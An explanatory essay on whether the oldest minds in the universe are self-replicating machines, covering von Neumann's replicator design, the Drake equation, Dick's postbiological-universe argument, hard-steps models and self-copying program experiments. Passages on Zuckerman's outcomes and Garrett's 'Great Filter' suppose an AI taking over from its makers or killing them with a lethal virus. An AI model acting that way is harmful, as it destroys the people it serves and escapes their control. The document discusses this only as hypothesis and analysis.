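# Machine intelligence elsewhere in the universe and what a self-replicating digital entity would want

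## What a self-replicating digital entity is

A self-replicating digital entity is a hypothetical machine intelligence that stores its program and memory as exact symbols, and can make working copies of itself and change its own program. The idea comes mostly from the study of extraterrestrial intelligence, where several writers have suggested that the oldest minds in the universe may be machines that outlasted the biological civilisations that built them. Nobody has observed such an entity. Some claims about it follow from physics or mathematics, others are inferences from computers and living things on Earth, and many are guesses.

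### Machine intelligence, and what "digital" adds

Machine intelligence means intelligence that runs on built or non-living hardware rather than on evolved living tissue. This requires a definition of intelligence that doesn't depend on brains. McCarthy (1971), a computer scientist writing about intelligence in the universe, described artificial intelligence (AI) as the study of intellectual mechanisms, as far as possible independently of how humans carry them out. According to *Xenology*, a survey of ideas about extraterrestrial life, the aerospace computer scientist Roger MacGowan treated thinking as a set of information-processing functions. He proposed five criteria for intelligence in any life-form, starting with the ability to react to events in its surroundings. Neither approach requires consciousness, which George Eliot had already separated from intelligence in 1879. In a passage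 quoted in *Babbage Meets Darwin*, a history of early ideas about machine reproduction, her narrator imagines a planet full of machines that do delicate and complicated things and feel nothing.

"Digital" describes how the entity's information is stored. An analogue record, such as the groove of a vinyl disc, can take any value within a range, so every copy adds a small error that later copies inherit. A digital record allows only a few values. Suppose 0 volts stands for the symbol 0 and 1 volt for the symbol 1. A memory cell that has drifted to 0.9 volts still reads as 1, and the copying circuit writes a fresh 1.0, so the copy doesn't inherit the drift. In his 1949 lectures, published after his death in *Theory of Self-Reproducing Automata* (1966), the mathematician John von Neumann pointed out that thirty two-state instruments, each with errors of perhaps 10 per cent, can together record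 a number to about one part in a billion.

Redundancy helps when a symbol flips outright. If a machine keeps three copies of each symbol and takes a majority vote, and each copy is wrong with probability p, the vote is wrong with probability 3p² − 2p³. If p is one in a million, that is about three in a trillion. This assumes that the copies fail independently, and a fault that hits all three at once defeats the vote. Von Neumann called such arrangements palliatives for failure, not cures. An "exact" copy is therefore only close to exact, and how close depends on how much spare memory and checking the entity chooses to use.

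Genes are also strings of discrete symbols, so life already copies its blueprint this way. But cells don't write what an animal learns during its life into its genes, so its offspring have to learn it again. A digital entity could pass on its memories, skills and goals symbol for symbol, which is the bigger difference from biology.

### How a machine can copy itself

Von Neumann started from the puzzle of how organisms can reproduce, and over time have more complicated descendants, when it seems that each generation of machines should be simpler than the last. A machine tool is more complicated than the things it makes, and a machine that builds another seems to need both a full description of its product and the means to follow that description.

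To resolve it he imagined a large container with about a dozen kinds of simple part floating in it in practically unlimited supply: switches, rigid girders, "muscles" that contract, and organs that weld or cut. For any machine X made of these parts there is a description, written φ(X), in the form of a linear chain that spells out in binary code how to build X. He then specified three devices:

- a constructor A, which reads φ(X), uses it up, and builds X from the floating parts;
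- a copier B, which takes any description and duplicates it without acting on what it describes;
- a controller C, which switches A and B on in the right order and handles the results.

If X is the combination A + B + C, and that combination is given its own description, φ(A + B + C), it replicates in three steps.

1. C sets B to work, and there are two copies of the description.
2. C sets A to work on one copy. A uses it up and produces a new A + B + C.
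3. C attaches the remaining copy to the new machine and cuts the pair loose.

The offspring has everything the parent started with. The parent has lost its only description, but von Neumann's editor pointed out that this is easy to fix by having B make three copies and letting the parent keep one.

The description φ(A + B + C) covers only the three devices and is simply copied into the offspring, so it doesn't need to contain a description of itself, and so on without end. Freitas and Merkle (2004) explain in *Kinematic Self-Replicating Machines* that replication avoids this paradox by using the same information twice, once interpreted as instructions and once uninterpreted as data. They add that molecular biologists later found the same arrangement in cells. Ribosomes correspond to the constructor, the enzyme DNA polymerase to the copier, molecules that switch genes on and off to the controller,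 and DNA to the description. The match is loose in places, since cells contain much more than these parts.

The scheme also permits modified offspring. The machine can carry a fourth component D, which can be anything and plays no part in replication. The description then becomes φ(A + B + C + D), and every offspring gets its own D. A random change in the part describing A, B or C will generally leave the next generation sterile. If the change is in the part describing D, the offspring still reproduces and passes on the altered D′. Von Neumann regarded this as a primitive heritable mutation. *Von Neumann and Natural Selection* notes that he considered self-replication alone trivial, since crystals do it, and was looking for the conditions for inherited variation.

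Most of what makes a digital entity a mind, including its goals, would presumably be in D. If so, its goals could change without stopping the copying. These changes could be random, but an entity able to read and write its own description could also modify itself by editing D on purpose.

Von Neumann showed that a machine can build another as complex as itself, or more complex, given suitable parts. The minimum size of such a machine is far less certain. He believed that below some threshold each generation would be simpler than the last. He guessed that the threshold was in the millions of parts, but admitted that he had no good estimate.

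### Software copies and physical copies

A program can replicate easily because it runs on a working computer and only has to write a file to blank memory to copy itself. Someone else has to build the computer and keep it powered. The program can multiply very fast, but only up to the number of machines that will run it.

A physical replicator has to make the computer as well. Von Neumann assumed ready-made parts, set the supply of energy aside for later, and conceded that starting from finished parts left out half of the problem, possibly the more important half. In *A Self-Reproducing Interstellar Probe*, Freitas (1980) tried to address some of what was missing. He described a starship that would brake into orbit around a moon of a giant planet and land a "seed" of 443 tonnes. Over 500 years the seed would build a factory, which would then produce one new starship every 500 years. Each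 fuelled ship would weigh about 10.7 million tonnes, of which roughly 10.1 million would be fusion fuel mined from the giant planet's atmosphere. Freitas reasoned that a probe must carry far more descriptive data than any replicating machine people had built, because it cannot expect to find finished components. He scaled the masses up from an existing starship study, offered the result as a demonstration of plausibility, and said its ultimate feasibility was unknown without a detailed design.

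Ellery (2022), in *Self-replicating probes are imminent*, lists the equipment in the Freitas seed, including power systems, excavators, haulers, chemical and material processors, a fabrication laboratory, assembly robots and repair machines. He argues that 3D printing would now merge several of these. His group has printed electric motors, and he proposes a way to print neural-network circuitry from similar materials. "Imminent" still seems a strong word, because a motor is only one component and a replicator must make every component, including the machines that make components. A designer could send the parts that are hardest to make, such as microchips, with the first probe, but replication would stop when the chips ran out.

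Dependence on surroundings is a matter of degree. Freitas points out that humans also need surroundings well stocked with air, water and food to reproduce. In practice, the two kinds of replicator differ in whether their surroundings must include somebody else's industry. A digital entity might well begin as software on its makers' computers and acquire mines and factories later, or never.

### Final and instrumental goals

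Suppose a woman wants to see her sister, who lives three hours away, so she wants a train ticket and an extra shift at work to pay for it. Seeing her sister is a final goal, which she wants for its own sake. The ticket and the shift are instrumental goals, which she wants because they help her get there. If her sister came to visit her instead, she would no longer want the ticket or the shift.

Saying that a machine "wants" something means that its program ranks possible outcomes and picks actions that lead towards the higher-ranked ones, whether or not it feels anything.

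A digital entity might copy itself because its makers gave it copying as a final goal. It might also copy itself as a means to another goal, because a thousand probes survey more stars than one. Or its copying might involve no goal, as with a virus, which copies itself because its ancestors did. From a distance these cases could look much the same, at least for a while. But once further copies stop being useful, an entity that copies itself only as a means has a reason to stop that the others lack.

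### The Drake equation and the Fermi paradox

People who search for extraterrestrial intelligence (the field goes by the acronym SETI) usually organise their ignorance with an equation named after the radio astronomer Frank Drake:

N = R × fp × ne × fl × fi × fc × L

N is the number of technological civilisations in the Galaxy at a given time. The factors, as Dick (2003), in *Bringing Culture to Cosmos*, sets them out, are:

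- R, the rate at which stars suitable for intelligent life form;
- fp, the fraction of those stars that have planets;
- ne, the number of planets per system with an environment suitable for life;
- fl, the fraction of suitable planets on which life appears;
- fi, the fraction of life-bearing planets on which intelligence emerges;
- fc, the fraction of planets with intelligent life that develop technological civilisations;
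- L, the lifetime of such a civilisation.

If the first six factors of the Drake equation multiply to one new civilisation a year, the number of civilisations, N, equals their average lifetime in years, L. A lifetime of 100 years gives 100 civilisations, and a lifetime of a million years gives a million. Dick notes that our own civilisation is the only data point for L, and it shows only that a civilisation can last 100 years with radio technology.

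Machine intelligence fits awkwardly into the Drake equation. If machines continue after their makers die out, someone has to decide whether L includes that extra time. The equation also has no factor for copying. It counts civilisations that arose separately, so a replicator that had spread from one home world to a thousand other systems would still add only one to N.

*Imagining the Alien* (Djorgovski, 2025) restates the premise of the Fermi paradox, that an advanced civilisation could explore the entire Galaxy in much less time than the Solar System has existed. Yet nobody has found any alien technology.

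### Where the idea came from

In June 1863 Samuel Butler, a sheep farmer in New Zealand who had been reading Darwin, published a letter titled *Darwin Among the Machines* in *The Press* of Christchurch. "We are ourselves creating our own successors," he wrote, though he thought machines would need people to breed and feed them until they developed reproductive organs of their own. A few years later the economist Alfred Marshall described a machine that makes slightly varying copies of itself and so undergoes natural selection; *Babbage Meets Darwin* recounts that his paper stayed unpublished until 1994. MacGowan and Ordway (1966), in *Intelligence in the universe*, were among the first to suggest that intelligence beyond Earth might be artificial. Around 1980 Freitas designed a self-replicating starship, crediting Calder and Boyce with earlier, briefer treatments of the idea, and the physicist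 Frank Tipler wrote a paper on replicating probes. Tipler, whose argument Ellery retells, built on a 1975 paper by Michael Hart and reasoned that any capable civilisation would send such probes, that none are here, and that extraterrestrial civilisations therefore do not exist. Dick observed in 2003 that Tipler's probes still served a biological species. He dropped that assumption and proposed a "postbiological" universe, in which most intelligence is machine intelligence.

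### What could count as evidence

There is no specimen to examine, so the safest claims are those that hold for every possible builder. Djorgovski suggests that only mathematics, physics, chemistry and information theory may be universal. Von Neumann's construction is one result that applies to any builder, and another is the rule that anything that uses energy must shed waste heat. Such results limit what an entity could do, but they are of very little use in predicting what it would choose.

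The closest evidence about what a self-replicating digital entity would choose comes from AI systems, programs that copy themselves and mutate inside computers, and living things on Earth. Djorgovski calls present-day AI effectively an alien intelligence, from which people may learn what to look for in the sky. That overstates the similarity, because engineers trained today's leading systems largely on human writing, which makes them poor examples of minds with no human ancestry. A behaviour seen in them shows that some machine can behave that way, but not how common the behaviour would be among machines with other makers.

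Astronomers can also search for the infrared glow of waste heat from very large structures, although dust-shrouded stars and other natural objects glow in the infrared too. Ellery lists places in the Solar System where a visiting probe might have left traces, including the asteroid belt, the Moon and the stable points that share the Moon's orbit around the Earth. Optical searches of those points and a survey of the lunar surface at half-metre resolution found nothing. The Moon's lava tubes remain unexplored, and nobody has mapped the rest of the Solar System finely enough to exclude a small probe.

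Searchers might also fail to recognise intelligence when they see it. *Expanding World Views* (2021) treats this as one of SETI's main difficulties, since intelligence could take a completely unfamiliar form. The opposite mistake, seeing intelligence where there is none, has a longer history. After Giovanni Schiaparelli reported lines on Mars in 1877, Percival Lowell spent years mapping them as irrigation canals, and spacecraft in the 1960s showed that there were no canals.

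If we found an alien probe, whether it could copy itself would be a clue to how far it had come, even before we understood much else about it. Valdes and Freitas (1980), in *Comparison of reproducing and nonreproducing starprobe strategies for galactic exploration*, worked out that a probe unable to copy itself would most likely have come from within about 1,000 light-years of the Sun, and a self-reproducing one probably from much farther away.

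## Machines built by a biological civilisation

The simplest origin for a digital entity is that somebody built it, or built the machines it descends from. Dick argues for a postbiological universe on the grounds that technological civilisations generally build such machines within a few thousand years, and that the machines then last so much longer than their makers that most intelligence is now machine intelligence.

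### Dick's three premises

The first premise is that other civilisations could be extremely old. Dick takes the universe to be 13.7 billion years old and supposes that the first Sun-like stars formed about 12.5 billion years ago, with enough heavy elements around for rocky planets. He allows five billion years for intelligence to evolve, roughly as long as it took on Earth, so the first intelligence would have appeared about 7.5 billion years ago, or four to five billion years ago in our own Galaxy. Other astronomers he cites give figures from 1.7 to 8 billion years, and he adopts that range for the maximum age of a civilisation.

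The bottom of the range, 1.7 billion years, is the astronomer Ray Norris's estimate of the median age of civilisations rather than a minimum, so half of them would be older. Correcting this strengthens Dick's argument. The premise would still hold if the figure were wrong by a billion years, though it does assume that Earth's timetable is fairly typical.

His second premise is that the lifetime of a technological civilisation, L, is more than 100 years and probably much more. The 100 years come from our own case. He argues for a longer lifetime by pointing out that individual civilisations on Earth have fallen many times while civilisation as a whole has lasted five thousand years, and he thinks some part of the world could rebuild even after a nuclear war. He worries more about natural catastrophes. If no civilisation can overcome them, he puts L between 100 years and tens of millions of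 years. If some can, L could approach the maximum age, which is billions of years. The lower bound of 100 years is therefore nearly certain, but any estimate above it is close to guesswork.

The third premise is that cultural evolution overtakes biological evolution. Here Dick introduces his Intelligence Principle, which is that cultures change mainly because their members try to preserve and extend their knowledge and intelligence, and that any society that can raise its intelligence will. He argues from competition, since greater intelligence helped *Homo sapiens* displace other hominids, and a society that turns down the chance of more intelligence puts itself at risk. The human brain's capacity has not changed for 100,000 years, and Dick expects its structure to limit what genetic engineering can add, so the large gains would have to come from AI.

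Most of the argument depends on this principle, but it has the least support. Dick reviews the existing theories of cultural evolution, finds none that is widely accepted, and concedes that he can only extrapolate from current trends. The competitive reasoning is also limited, because a country that bans AI may lose out to a neighbour that doesn't, but this would not apply to a planet under one government.

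A civilisation could also improve its intelligence without being replaced by its machines. Zuckerman (2026), in *Broadband Searches for Extraterrestrial Technological Intelligence*, lists three possible outcomes: AI remains the helper of a biological species that keeps control, the two develop side by side and the interests of both still matter, or AI takes over and biology becomes insignificant. The Intelligence Principle is compatible with all three, but Dick's argument requires something close to the takeover, or at least machines that outlast the biology.

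He starts the clock for L at the arrival of electronic computers, which he treats as almost simultaneous with radio, and gives this timetable:

| L (years) | Stage of cultural evolution | Effect on the search for extraterrestrial intelligence |
|---|---|---|
| Under 100 | Biological | Civilisations are scarce but at a level comparable to ours, so radio and optical searches could work |
| 100 to 1,000 | Hybrid of machine and organism | Searchers need hybrid techniques |
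| Over 1,000 | Postbiological | Direct radio or optical contact is unlikely |

The boundaries are Dick's judgement, based largely on forecasts by the roboticist Hans Moravec, the inventor Ray Kurzweil and Tipler.

### One in a million

Dick concludes that only one civilisation in a million is biological. He bases this on the assumption that a civilisation's biological phase lasts about a thousand years and what follows lasts a billion.

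Suppose technological civilisations arise in the Galaxy at a steady rate of r per year, and each stays biological for b years on average. At any given time there are then r × b biological civilisations. Suppose also that a share q of them complete the transition to machine intelligence, and that the machine civilisations last D years on average. There are then r × q × D of those. Dividing one by the other gives

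biological civilisations / machine civilisations = b / (qD)

With b fixed at 1,000 years, the answer depends heavily on the other two numbers:

| Share completing the transition (q) | Machine lifetime (D) | Biological civilisations per machine civilisation |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 billion years | 1 in 1,000,000 |
| 0.01 | 1 billion years | 1 in 10,000 |
| 0.1 | 1 million years | 1 in 100 |
| 0.1 | 10,000 years | 1 |

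Dick's figure is the top row, where every civilisation makes the transition and the machines last a billion years. Nobody has measured q or D, so I put little weight on "one in a million" as a number. The weaker claim that machines are in the majority is much easier to defend, because it only requires qD to exceed b. If one civilisation in ten makes the transition, the machines only need to last more than 10,000 years.

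The rate r at which technological civilisations arise cancels out of the ratio, so the ratio is the same in a crowded Galaxy and an empty one. With Dick's values, if one technological civilisation arises every billion years, the expected number of machine civilisations at any time is one, and the expected number of biological ones is one millionth. If one arises every trillion years, the expected number of machine civilisations falls to one thousandth, so the Galaxy is almost certainly empty, but the ratio of biological to machine civilisations is still one to a million. Dick's argument is therefore about what kind of intelligence to expect if there is any, and r determines how likely there is to be any.

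### Shostak, Rees and Schneider

Seth Shostak, an astronomer at the SETI Institute, also argues that a civilisation able to send signals will soon turn into machine intelligence if its technology develops on a schedule similar to ours. In *Electronic E.T.*, a Space.com article, he writes that humans invented radio around 1900 and the computer in 1945, and already make cheap devices with more computing power than a human brain. Edwards (2010) reports Shostak's worry that searches aimed at worlds with liquid water and an atmosphere may be "chasing a very short-lived prey".

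The astrophysicists Martin Rees and Mario Livio argue in Scientific American's *Most Aliens May Be Artificial Intelligence, Not Life as We Know It* that chemistry and metabolism limit the size and processing power of organic brains, perhaps to not much more than humans have now, and that electronic computers don't have those limits. They expect organic intelligence to lead on Earth for perhaps another century or two, followed by machines for up to billions of years. Life on other planets is very unlikely to have developed in step with life on Earth, and around a star older than the Sun it could have had a head start of a billion years or more. We would therefore have to be very lucky to find another civilisation during the few centuries before machines overtake organic intelligence there.

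In a 2016 essay in Nautilus, the philosopher Susan Schneider likewise expects the transition to take only a few hundred years. Neurons fire at most about 200 times a second, while transistors switch billions of times, and an AI can keep backups and survive conditions that would kill an organism. But she prefers the word "postbiological" to "artificial", because someone could reach superhuman intelligence by enhancing a biological brain, or build a computer out of biological material. Her claim is therefore broader than Dick's, and could be true even if none of the oldest minds in the universe is a digital entity that can copy itself symbol for symbol.

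These agreements shouldn't count as independent evidence. Dick cites Shostak, Schneider cites Dick, Rees and Shostak, and all of them extrapolate from one planet.

### Drake's equation with the uncertainty left in

De Visscher (2020), in *Artificial versus Biological Intelligence in the Cosmos*, compared the two using linked versions of the Drake equation, one for biological intelligences detectable across interstellar space and one for artificial ones. Because the inputs are uncertain, he chose a range for each factor instead of a single value. A computer drew a random value from each range, multiplied the values to get one possible number of civilisations, and repeated this at least 100,000 times.

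For most factors, every tenfold step in the range was equally likely, so a value between 0.01 and 0.1 came up as often as one between 0.1 and 1. The fraction of intelligent species that learn to communicate between stars ranged from 0.01 to 1. De Visscher assumed that building a capable AI is an additional hurdle of the same difficulty, so the range for artificial intelligence was 0.0001 to 1. Lifetimes ranged from 100 years to 10 billion years. In the base case, the median lifetime was 1,000 years for biological civilisations and a million years for artificial ones. A second scenario raised the biological median to a million years, and a third kept it at 1,000 years but raised the artificial median to 100 million years.

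He also tried a version of the base case in which life itself hardly ever begins. The results for the Milky Way were:

| Scenario | Artificial intelligence dominates | Biological intelligence dominates | Neither exists |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base case | 48.2% | 15.7% | 36.1% |
| Longer-lived biology | 48.0% | 29.1% | 22.9% |
| Longer-lived machines | 75.0% | 3.4% | 21.6% |
| Life extremely rare | 3.5% | 1.5% | about 95% |

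For the whole visible universe, artificial intelligence dominated in more than 99% of the draws in each of the first three scenarios. De Visscher calls the conclusion very robust.

I think much of the robustness comes from the scoring. He counted a region as dominated by AI whenever it contained any, however many biological civilisations it contained, reasoning that machines would spread faster. In the scenario with longer-lived biology, the median number of biological civilisations in the Galaxy was 68, against 0.68 artificial ones. His rule counts this scenario as dominated by AI, although a simple head count would favour biology. The additional hurdle he describes should lower the median about tenfold, but the medians differ a hundredfold, so the simulation may have made machine civilisations rarer than he intended. The base case avoids the scoring problem but assumes that machines typically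 last a thousand times longer than their makers, which is much of what Dick was trying to establish.

I think the run with extremely rare life is the most useful. De Visscher otherwise excluded very low probabilities of life, because they would require a universe far larger than the visible part to explain our existence, and he considers such models untestable. When he allowed them, AI was still more likely than biology on his scoring, even though the Galaxy was empty about 95% of the time and the visible universe about 70% of the time.

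### If intelligence is rare

The kind of machine intelligence Dick envisions needs a biological species able to build it. Centauri Dreams, a blog about interstellar flight, notes in a discussion of Rees's views that life could be widespread and still consist mostly of lichen and pond scum.

The best-known argument that builders are rare comes from the physicist Brandon Carter, who in 1983 noticed a coincidence. In round numbers, humans appeared when the Earth was 5 billion years old, and the Sun's stable lifetime is 10 billion years. Carter could see no reason for the pace of evolution to have anything to do with how long a star burns. He therefore considered how long intelligent observers would typically take to evolve, compared with the lifetime of the star:

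- If they typically take much less time, we should have appeared much earlier.
- If they take about the same time, two unrelated processes happen to match, which Carter thought implausible.
- If they typically take much longer, then on most planets the star dies first. On the few planets where observers do appear, they will usually appear late, as we did.

Carter chose the last option and attributed the long typical time to "hard steps". These are steps that evolution must complete to produce intelligence, each of which takes much longer on average than the time available.

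The arithmetic is unforgiving. If a step takes a years on average and only T years are available, the chance of completing it is about T/a. For n hard steps that must happen in order, the chance is about

Tⁿ / (n! × a₁ × a₂ × … × aₙ)

where n! is the number of possible orders, only one of which will do. With five steps that each take ten times longer than the time available, the chance is about one in 12 million. Since the chance grows as Tⁿ, a planet with twice as much time would have 32 times the chance. *If Loud Aliens Explain Human Earliness, Quiet Aliens Are Also Rare* (2021) notes that researchers introduced the same model in 1953 to describe how cancer appears after a series of mutations, and that its power law in timing has since been confirmed there. This is decent evidence for the mathematics, but doesn't tell us whether evolution on Earth had any hard steps.

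Mills, Macalady and colleagues (2024) argue in *A reassessment of the "hard-steps" model for the evolution of intelligent life* that intelligent life on Earth may have evolved without any hard, or improbable, steps. They consider the five most popular candidates: the origin of life, photosynthesis that produces oxygen, complex (eukaryotic) cells, animal multicellularity, and *Homo sapiens*. Each seems to have happened only once, and they are spaced fairly evenly through Earth's history, as the model predicts. People usually take the fact that each happened only once as a sign that the steps were improbable.

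Mills and colleagues suggest other reasons an event might look unique. It may have happened several times, with all but one of the lineages dying out without a recognisable trace. Or the first lineage to succeed may have filled the available niche and kept later ones from getting started. It may even have destroyed the conditions it arose in, as when photosynthesis filled the air with oxygen and ended the chemistry that had allowed life to begin. Their example is the amoeba *Paulinella*, whose ancestors acquired photosynthetic bacteria only about 100 million years ago, independently of the ancestors of plants. Only three photosynthetic species are known. If these had lived and died out a billion years ago, we would almost certainly not know about them, and would still think that photosynthetic bacteria had been acquired this way only once.

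One proposed explanation for the late arrival of humans is that the Earth's surface was unsuitable for complex life for most of its history. Our timing would then reflect how long the planet took to change, contrary to Carter's claim that there was nothing to delay us.

I find this a persuasive reason not to treat hard steps as established. It isn't evidence that builders are common, since a slow planetary process could also be rare, and Mills and colleagues don't claim to have falsified Carter's model. The dispute matters for Dick's argument because it affects r, the rate at which civilisations arise. They could arise often, only once, or at almost any rate in between.

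*Dissolving the Fermi Paradox* (Sandberg, Drexler and Ord, 2018) applies that range to the Drake equation, where people tend to put in one best guess for each factor as if they knew it. If you give equal odds to a Galaxy with about 1,000 other civilisations and one where the expected number is a millionth, the average is about 500, but there is a 50% chance that nobody is there. With realistic uncertainty in all the factors, Sandberg and colleagues found a substantial probability, before considering any evidence from the sky, that we are alone in the observable universe. De Visscher reports that in their simulation using values from the literature, we were alone in the Milky Way about 30% of the time.

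### If the makers refuse, or don't survive

Machines already beat both their programmers and the world champions at chess and Go. These results disprove, as a general rule, some scientists' view that machines can only become as smart as their designers, an objection that Smithsonian Magazine mentions alongside Shostak's argument.

A better objection is that a civilisation could foresee being dominated by intelligent machines and decide not to build them. Dick quotes MacGowan and Ordway, who thought in 1966 that a society could avoid such domination only by keeping its machines clearly less intelligent than itself, and by regularly destroying them or wiping their memories. Freethink's *Why aliens are likely to be AI* accepts that some civilisations may have stopped AI, but "surely not all of them."

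That reply shows that some machine civilisations would exist if biological ones were common, but it doesn't preserve Dick's number, because civilisations that refuse might also survive for a very long time. If only one in a thousand refuses but lasts a billion years in biological form, the average biological phase b rises from a thousand years to about a million, and the share of biological civilisations rises from one in a million to one in a thousand. If half refused and lasted as long as the machines, the two kinds would be about equally common.

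Dick answers that moral and political restraints weaken over long periods. This seems right if each generation has the same chance of abandoning a ban on machine intelligence. If that chance were 1% per century, about 37% of the civilisations that began with a ban would still have it after 10,000 years, and fewer than one in 20,000 would after 100,000 years. But the chance may fall over time, because a civilisation that has kept a ban for 10,000 years has probably become good at keeping it.

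The makers might also destroy themselves before the question is settled. Garrett (2024), in *Is Artificial Intelligence the great filter that makes advanced technical civilisations rare*, proposes that AI is a "Great Filter", a barrier that stops nearly all civilisations from lasting or spreading. He expects AI to advance much faster than spaceflight, so a civilisation would face the danger while still confined to one planet. Rival groups might hand weapons to AI systems and end up in a nuclear war, or a superintelligent AI might decide that its makers were a nuisance and release a lethal virus. Garrett concludes that technological civilisations typically last 100 to 200 years. He puts this into an optimistic version of the Drake equation, in which the number of communicating civilisations in the Galaxy is about 0.01 times their lifetime in years, and gets one or two at a time.

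The two disasters affect Dick's argument in opposite ways. A nuclear war that wipes out the makers and their computers lowers q. An AI that kills its makers and carries on shortens b and leaves a machine civilisation behind, which is the outcome Dick predicts, though by a more violent route. Garrett's argument requires the machines to perish too. He says they do, citing the lack of any sign of civilisations spread across stars or galaxies, but he explains how they would perish much less fully than how their makers would.

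The filter would also have to be extremely reliable. If the biological phase lasts 200 years and surviving machines last a billion, all but one in five million civilisations would have to fail for biological civilisations to be as common as machine ones. If 99% fail, machine civilisations still outnumber biological ones by 50,000 to one. A filter that strict is possible if the surviving machines are short-lived, but I don't see how the difficulty of controlling AI could produce it alone.

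*Blink and you'll miss it* (Garrett, 2025) supposes instead that postbiological civilisations may survive for very long periods but quickly move on to technologies we can't detect. If technology improves exponentially at a rate α, and stays detectable until it has improved by some total factor, the detectable period is the natural logarithm of that factor divided by α. For a millionfold improvement and a doubling time of one year, this is about 20 years. The millionfold figure is a guess, but because of the logarithm, the result doesn't depend on it very much. Garrett has now used the silence to support short lifetimes in one paper and long ones in another. It is consistent with both, which suggests that it is a poor guide to D.

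### How far Earth supports the premise

Earth is the only place where we can observe the transition, if that is what is happening. On Dick's timescale, it has barely begun. About 80 years have passed since the first electronic computers and about 125 since radio, so we are near the boundary between his biological and hybrid stages.

The early part of Tipler's timetable looks accurate so far. He predicted in 1994 that people would be able to build a machine as intelligent as a human in thirty-odd years, or roughly now. Garrett wrote in 2025 that artificial general intelligence, which matches human abilities in every area, could arrive before 2030. He also cites trends suggesting that AI performance doubles every quarter, though that figure means little without a stated measure of performance. In his earlier paper, Garrett noted progress towards systems that can improve parts of their own development,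 which is more relevant to a digital entity than skill at chess. A civilisation can evidently go from radio to machines that outperform it at many intellectual tasks in little more than a century.

That supports a short b. It is much weaker evidence about q and almost no evidence about D, because no machine on Earth has yet had to manage without people. Voyager 1, the spacecraft we have sent furthest, gives some idea of how far machines are from being able to. Il Post's *E se anche quelle extraterrestri fossero intelligenze artificiali?* (2026) describes the probe, launched in 1977 and now more than 25 billion kilometres away, as still transmitting but nearly out of power. It can't build a new battery, let alone a replacement for itself.

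Using Earth as evidence has another problem, similar to the one Carter noticed. Only a civilisation with computers is likely to think much about whether civilisations turn into computers, so we would find ourselves on a planet that had invented them whether such planets were common or ours was the only one. Our history can show that the first steps are possible and roughly how fast they can happen, but not how many other civilisations have taken them.

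## Digital replicators that arise without a maker

Dick's argument depends on a biological species building the first machines. If self-copying digital systems could start by themselves, as life presumably did, machine intelligence might exist even where there had never been a technological civilisation. Nobody has seen such a system appear in nature, but researchers have seen self-copying programs appear inside computers from random bytes and a set of rules for running them.

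### Replicators from random bytes

In *Computational Life*, Agüera y Arcas, Alakuijala and colleagues (2024) filled a simulated "soup" with 131,072 programs, each a string of 64 random bytes. Their main language was BFF, an extension of the minimal programming language Brainfuck. Only ten of the 256 possible byte values are instructions in BFF. These move a read head and a write head, add or subtract one, copy a byte from one head's position to the other's, and mark the ends of loops.

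In each round, or epoch, the computer pairs programs at random, joins each pair into one string of 128 bytes and runs it for a limited number of steps. Then it cuts the string in half and puts both halves back in the soup. The instructions act on the same string that contains them, so a program can overwrite itself and its partner. Nothing in the set-up rewards copying, yet self-copying programs took over the soup within 16,000 epochs in 40% of 1,000 runs.

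A replicator may copy only part of itself, or write the copy a few bytes out of place, so it is hard to find by inspecting single programs. The group therefore measured how much better the whole soup compresses than expected from its mix of bytes. They took the entropy of the individual bytes, which is 8 bits per byte if all 256 values are equally common, and subtracted the bits per byte left after compression. Random bytes don't compress, so the result is close to zero. If the soup is full of copies of one program made of 64 different bytes, the byte entropy is 6 bits and the soup compresses to almost nothing, so the result is close to 6.

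They also gave every byte its own label, which was copied along with it. A soup starts with about 8 million labels. The number settles at around 3 million unless a replicator takes over, in which case it collapses suddenly as a few ancestors' bytes replace all the others. In one run, the labels led back to a single program at about epoch 2,355.

To test whether replicators were present by chance from the start, the group stopped 1,000 runs after 128 epochs and found that replicators had taken over in only three. When the group planted one hand-written replicator in each soup, replicators took over in 22% of runs in the same time, so most new replicators probably die out. Replicators still took over in about half of the long runs when there was no mutation and the pairings were fixed in advance. The group concluded that replicators arise mainly because programs rewrite themselves and each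 other.

Knierim, Versari and colleagues (2026), in *BFF*, a team that includes two of the original authors, have since weakened that conclusion. They built a detector that tests one program at a time. It runs the program next to random noise, runs the offspring next to fresh noise, and continues for five generations. If at least 48 of the 64 bytes reliably come through in the right places, the program counts as a replicator. This let them count how many programs they had to test before the first replicator turned up:

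| Source of the programs | Average number tested |
|---|---|
| Interacting soup | 5 million |
| Random bytes, all values equally likely | 29 million |
| Random bytes, half of them instructions | 450,000 |
| As above, with the value 64 added to the instruction group | 94,000 |

Random sampling easily beats the interacting soup, but only after somebody has tuned the mix of bytes. The value 64 helps because it can set the two heads exactly one program length apart, which the experimenters knew. When they made all values equally likely and mutated existing programs at 1% per byte instead of drawing new ones, the average rose to 440 million. The untuned figures seem more relevant to origins without a maker, though a natural chemistry wouldn't contain its ingredients in equal amounts either. Replicators also still need interaction to spread, since programs that never interact can't overwrite each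 other.

A chance of one in 29 million is about the same as the chance of guessing three bytes correctly. Replication is that easy in BFF because the language has a copy instruction, and a program only needs to put a loop around it. SUBLEQ has a single instruction, which subtracts and jumps. The shortest replicator that Agüera y Arcas and colleagues could write in it was 60 bytes long, or 25 bytes in a variant of the language they designed to allow a shorter one. Replicators planted in soups of these languages often took over, but none arose from random bytes in billions of executions. If exactly one 25-byte string worked, the chance of drawing it would be about one in 10⁶⁰. Many other strings would presumably work too, but the odds are evidently still very poor.

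### Tierra and Avida

In older experiments, researchers started with a replicator and observed what it evolved into. For *An Approach to the Synthesis of Life*, the biologist Ray (1991) wrote an 80-instruction program that could only copy itself, and released it into a virtual computer called Tierra. The program measures its own length, allocates a block of memory that size, and copies itself there one instruction at a time. Tierra gives each program slices of processor time, occasionally flips bits, and removes old or error-prone programs when memory fills up.

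Parasites usually appeared within the first few million instructions. The ancestor marks the start of its copying routine with the pattern 1100 and its own end with 1110. One mutation can turn the first pattern into the second, so the program measures its length as only 45 instructions and its offspring lack the copying routine. Tierra stops programs from overwriting each other's memory but lets them run each other's code, so the 45-instruction offspring searches nearby memory for a copying routine and runs its neighbour's.

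Some hosts then evolved immunity, and some parasites evolved ways around it. Hyper-parasites appeared that captured a parasite's processor time and used it to copy themselves. After they drove the parasites extinct, programs evolved that could copy themselves only in groups, followed by cheats that exploited the groups. Ray designed none of these programs. According to Messenger, a University of Delaware publication, the smallest replicator to evolve had 22 instructions and reproduced almost six times faster than the ancestor.

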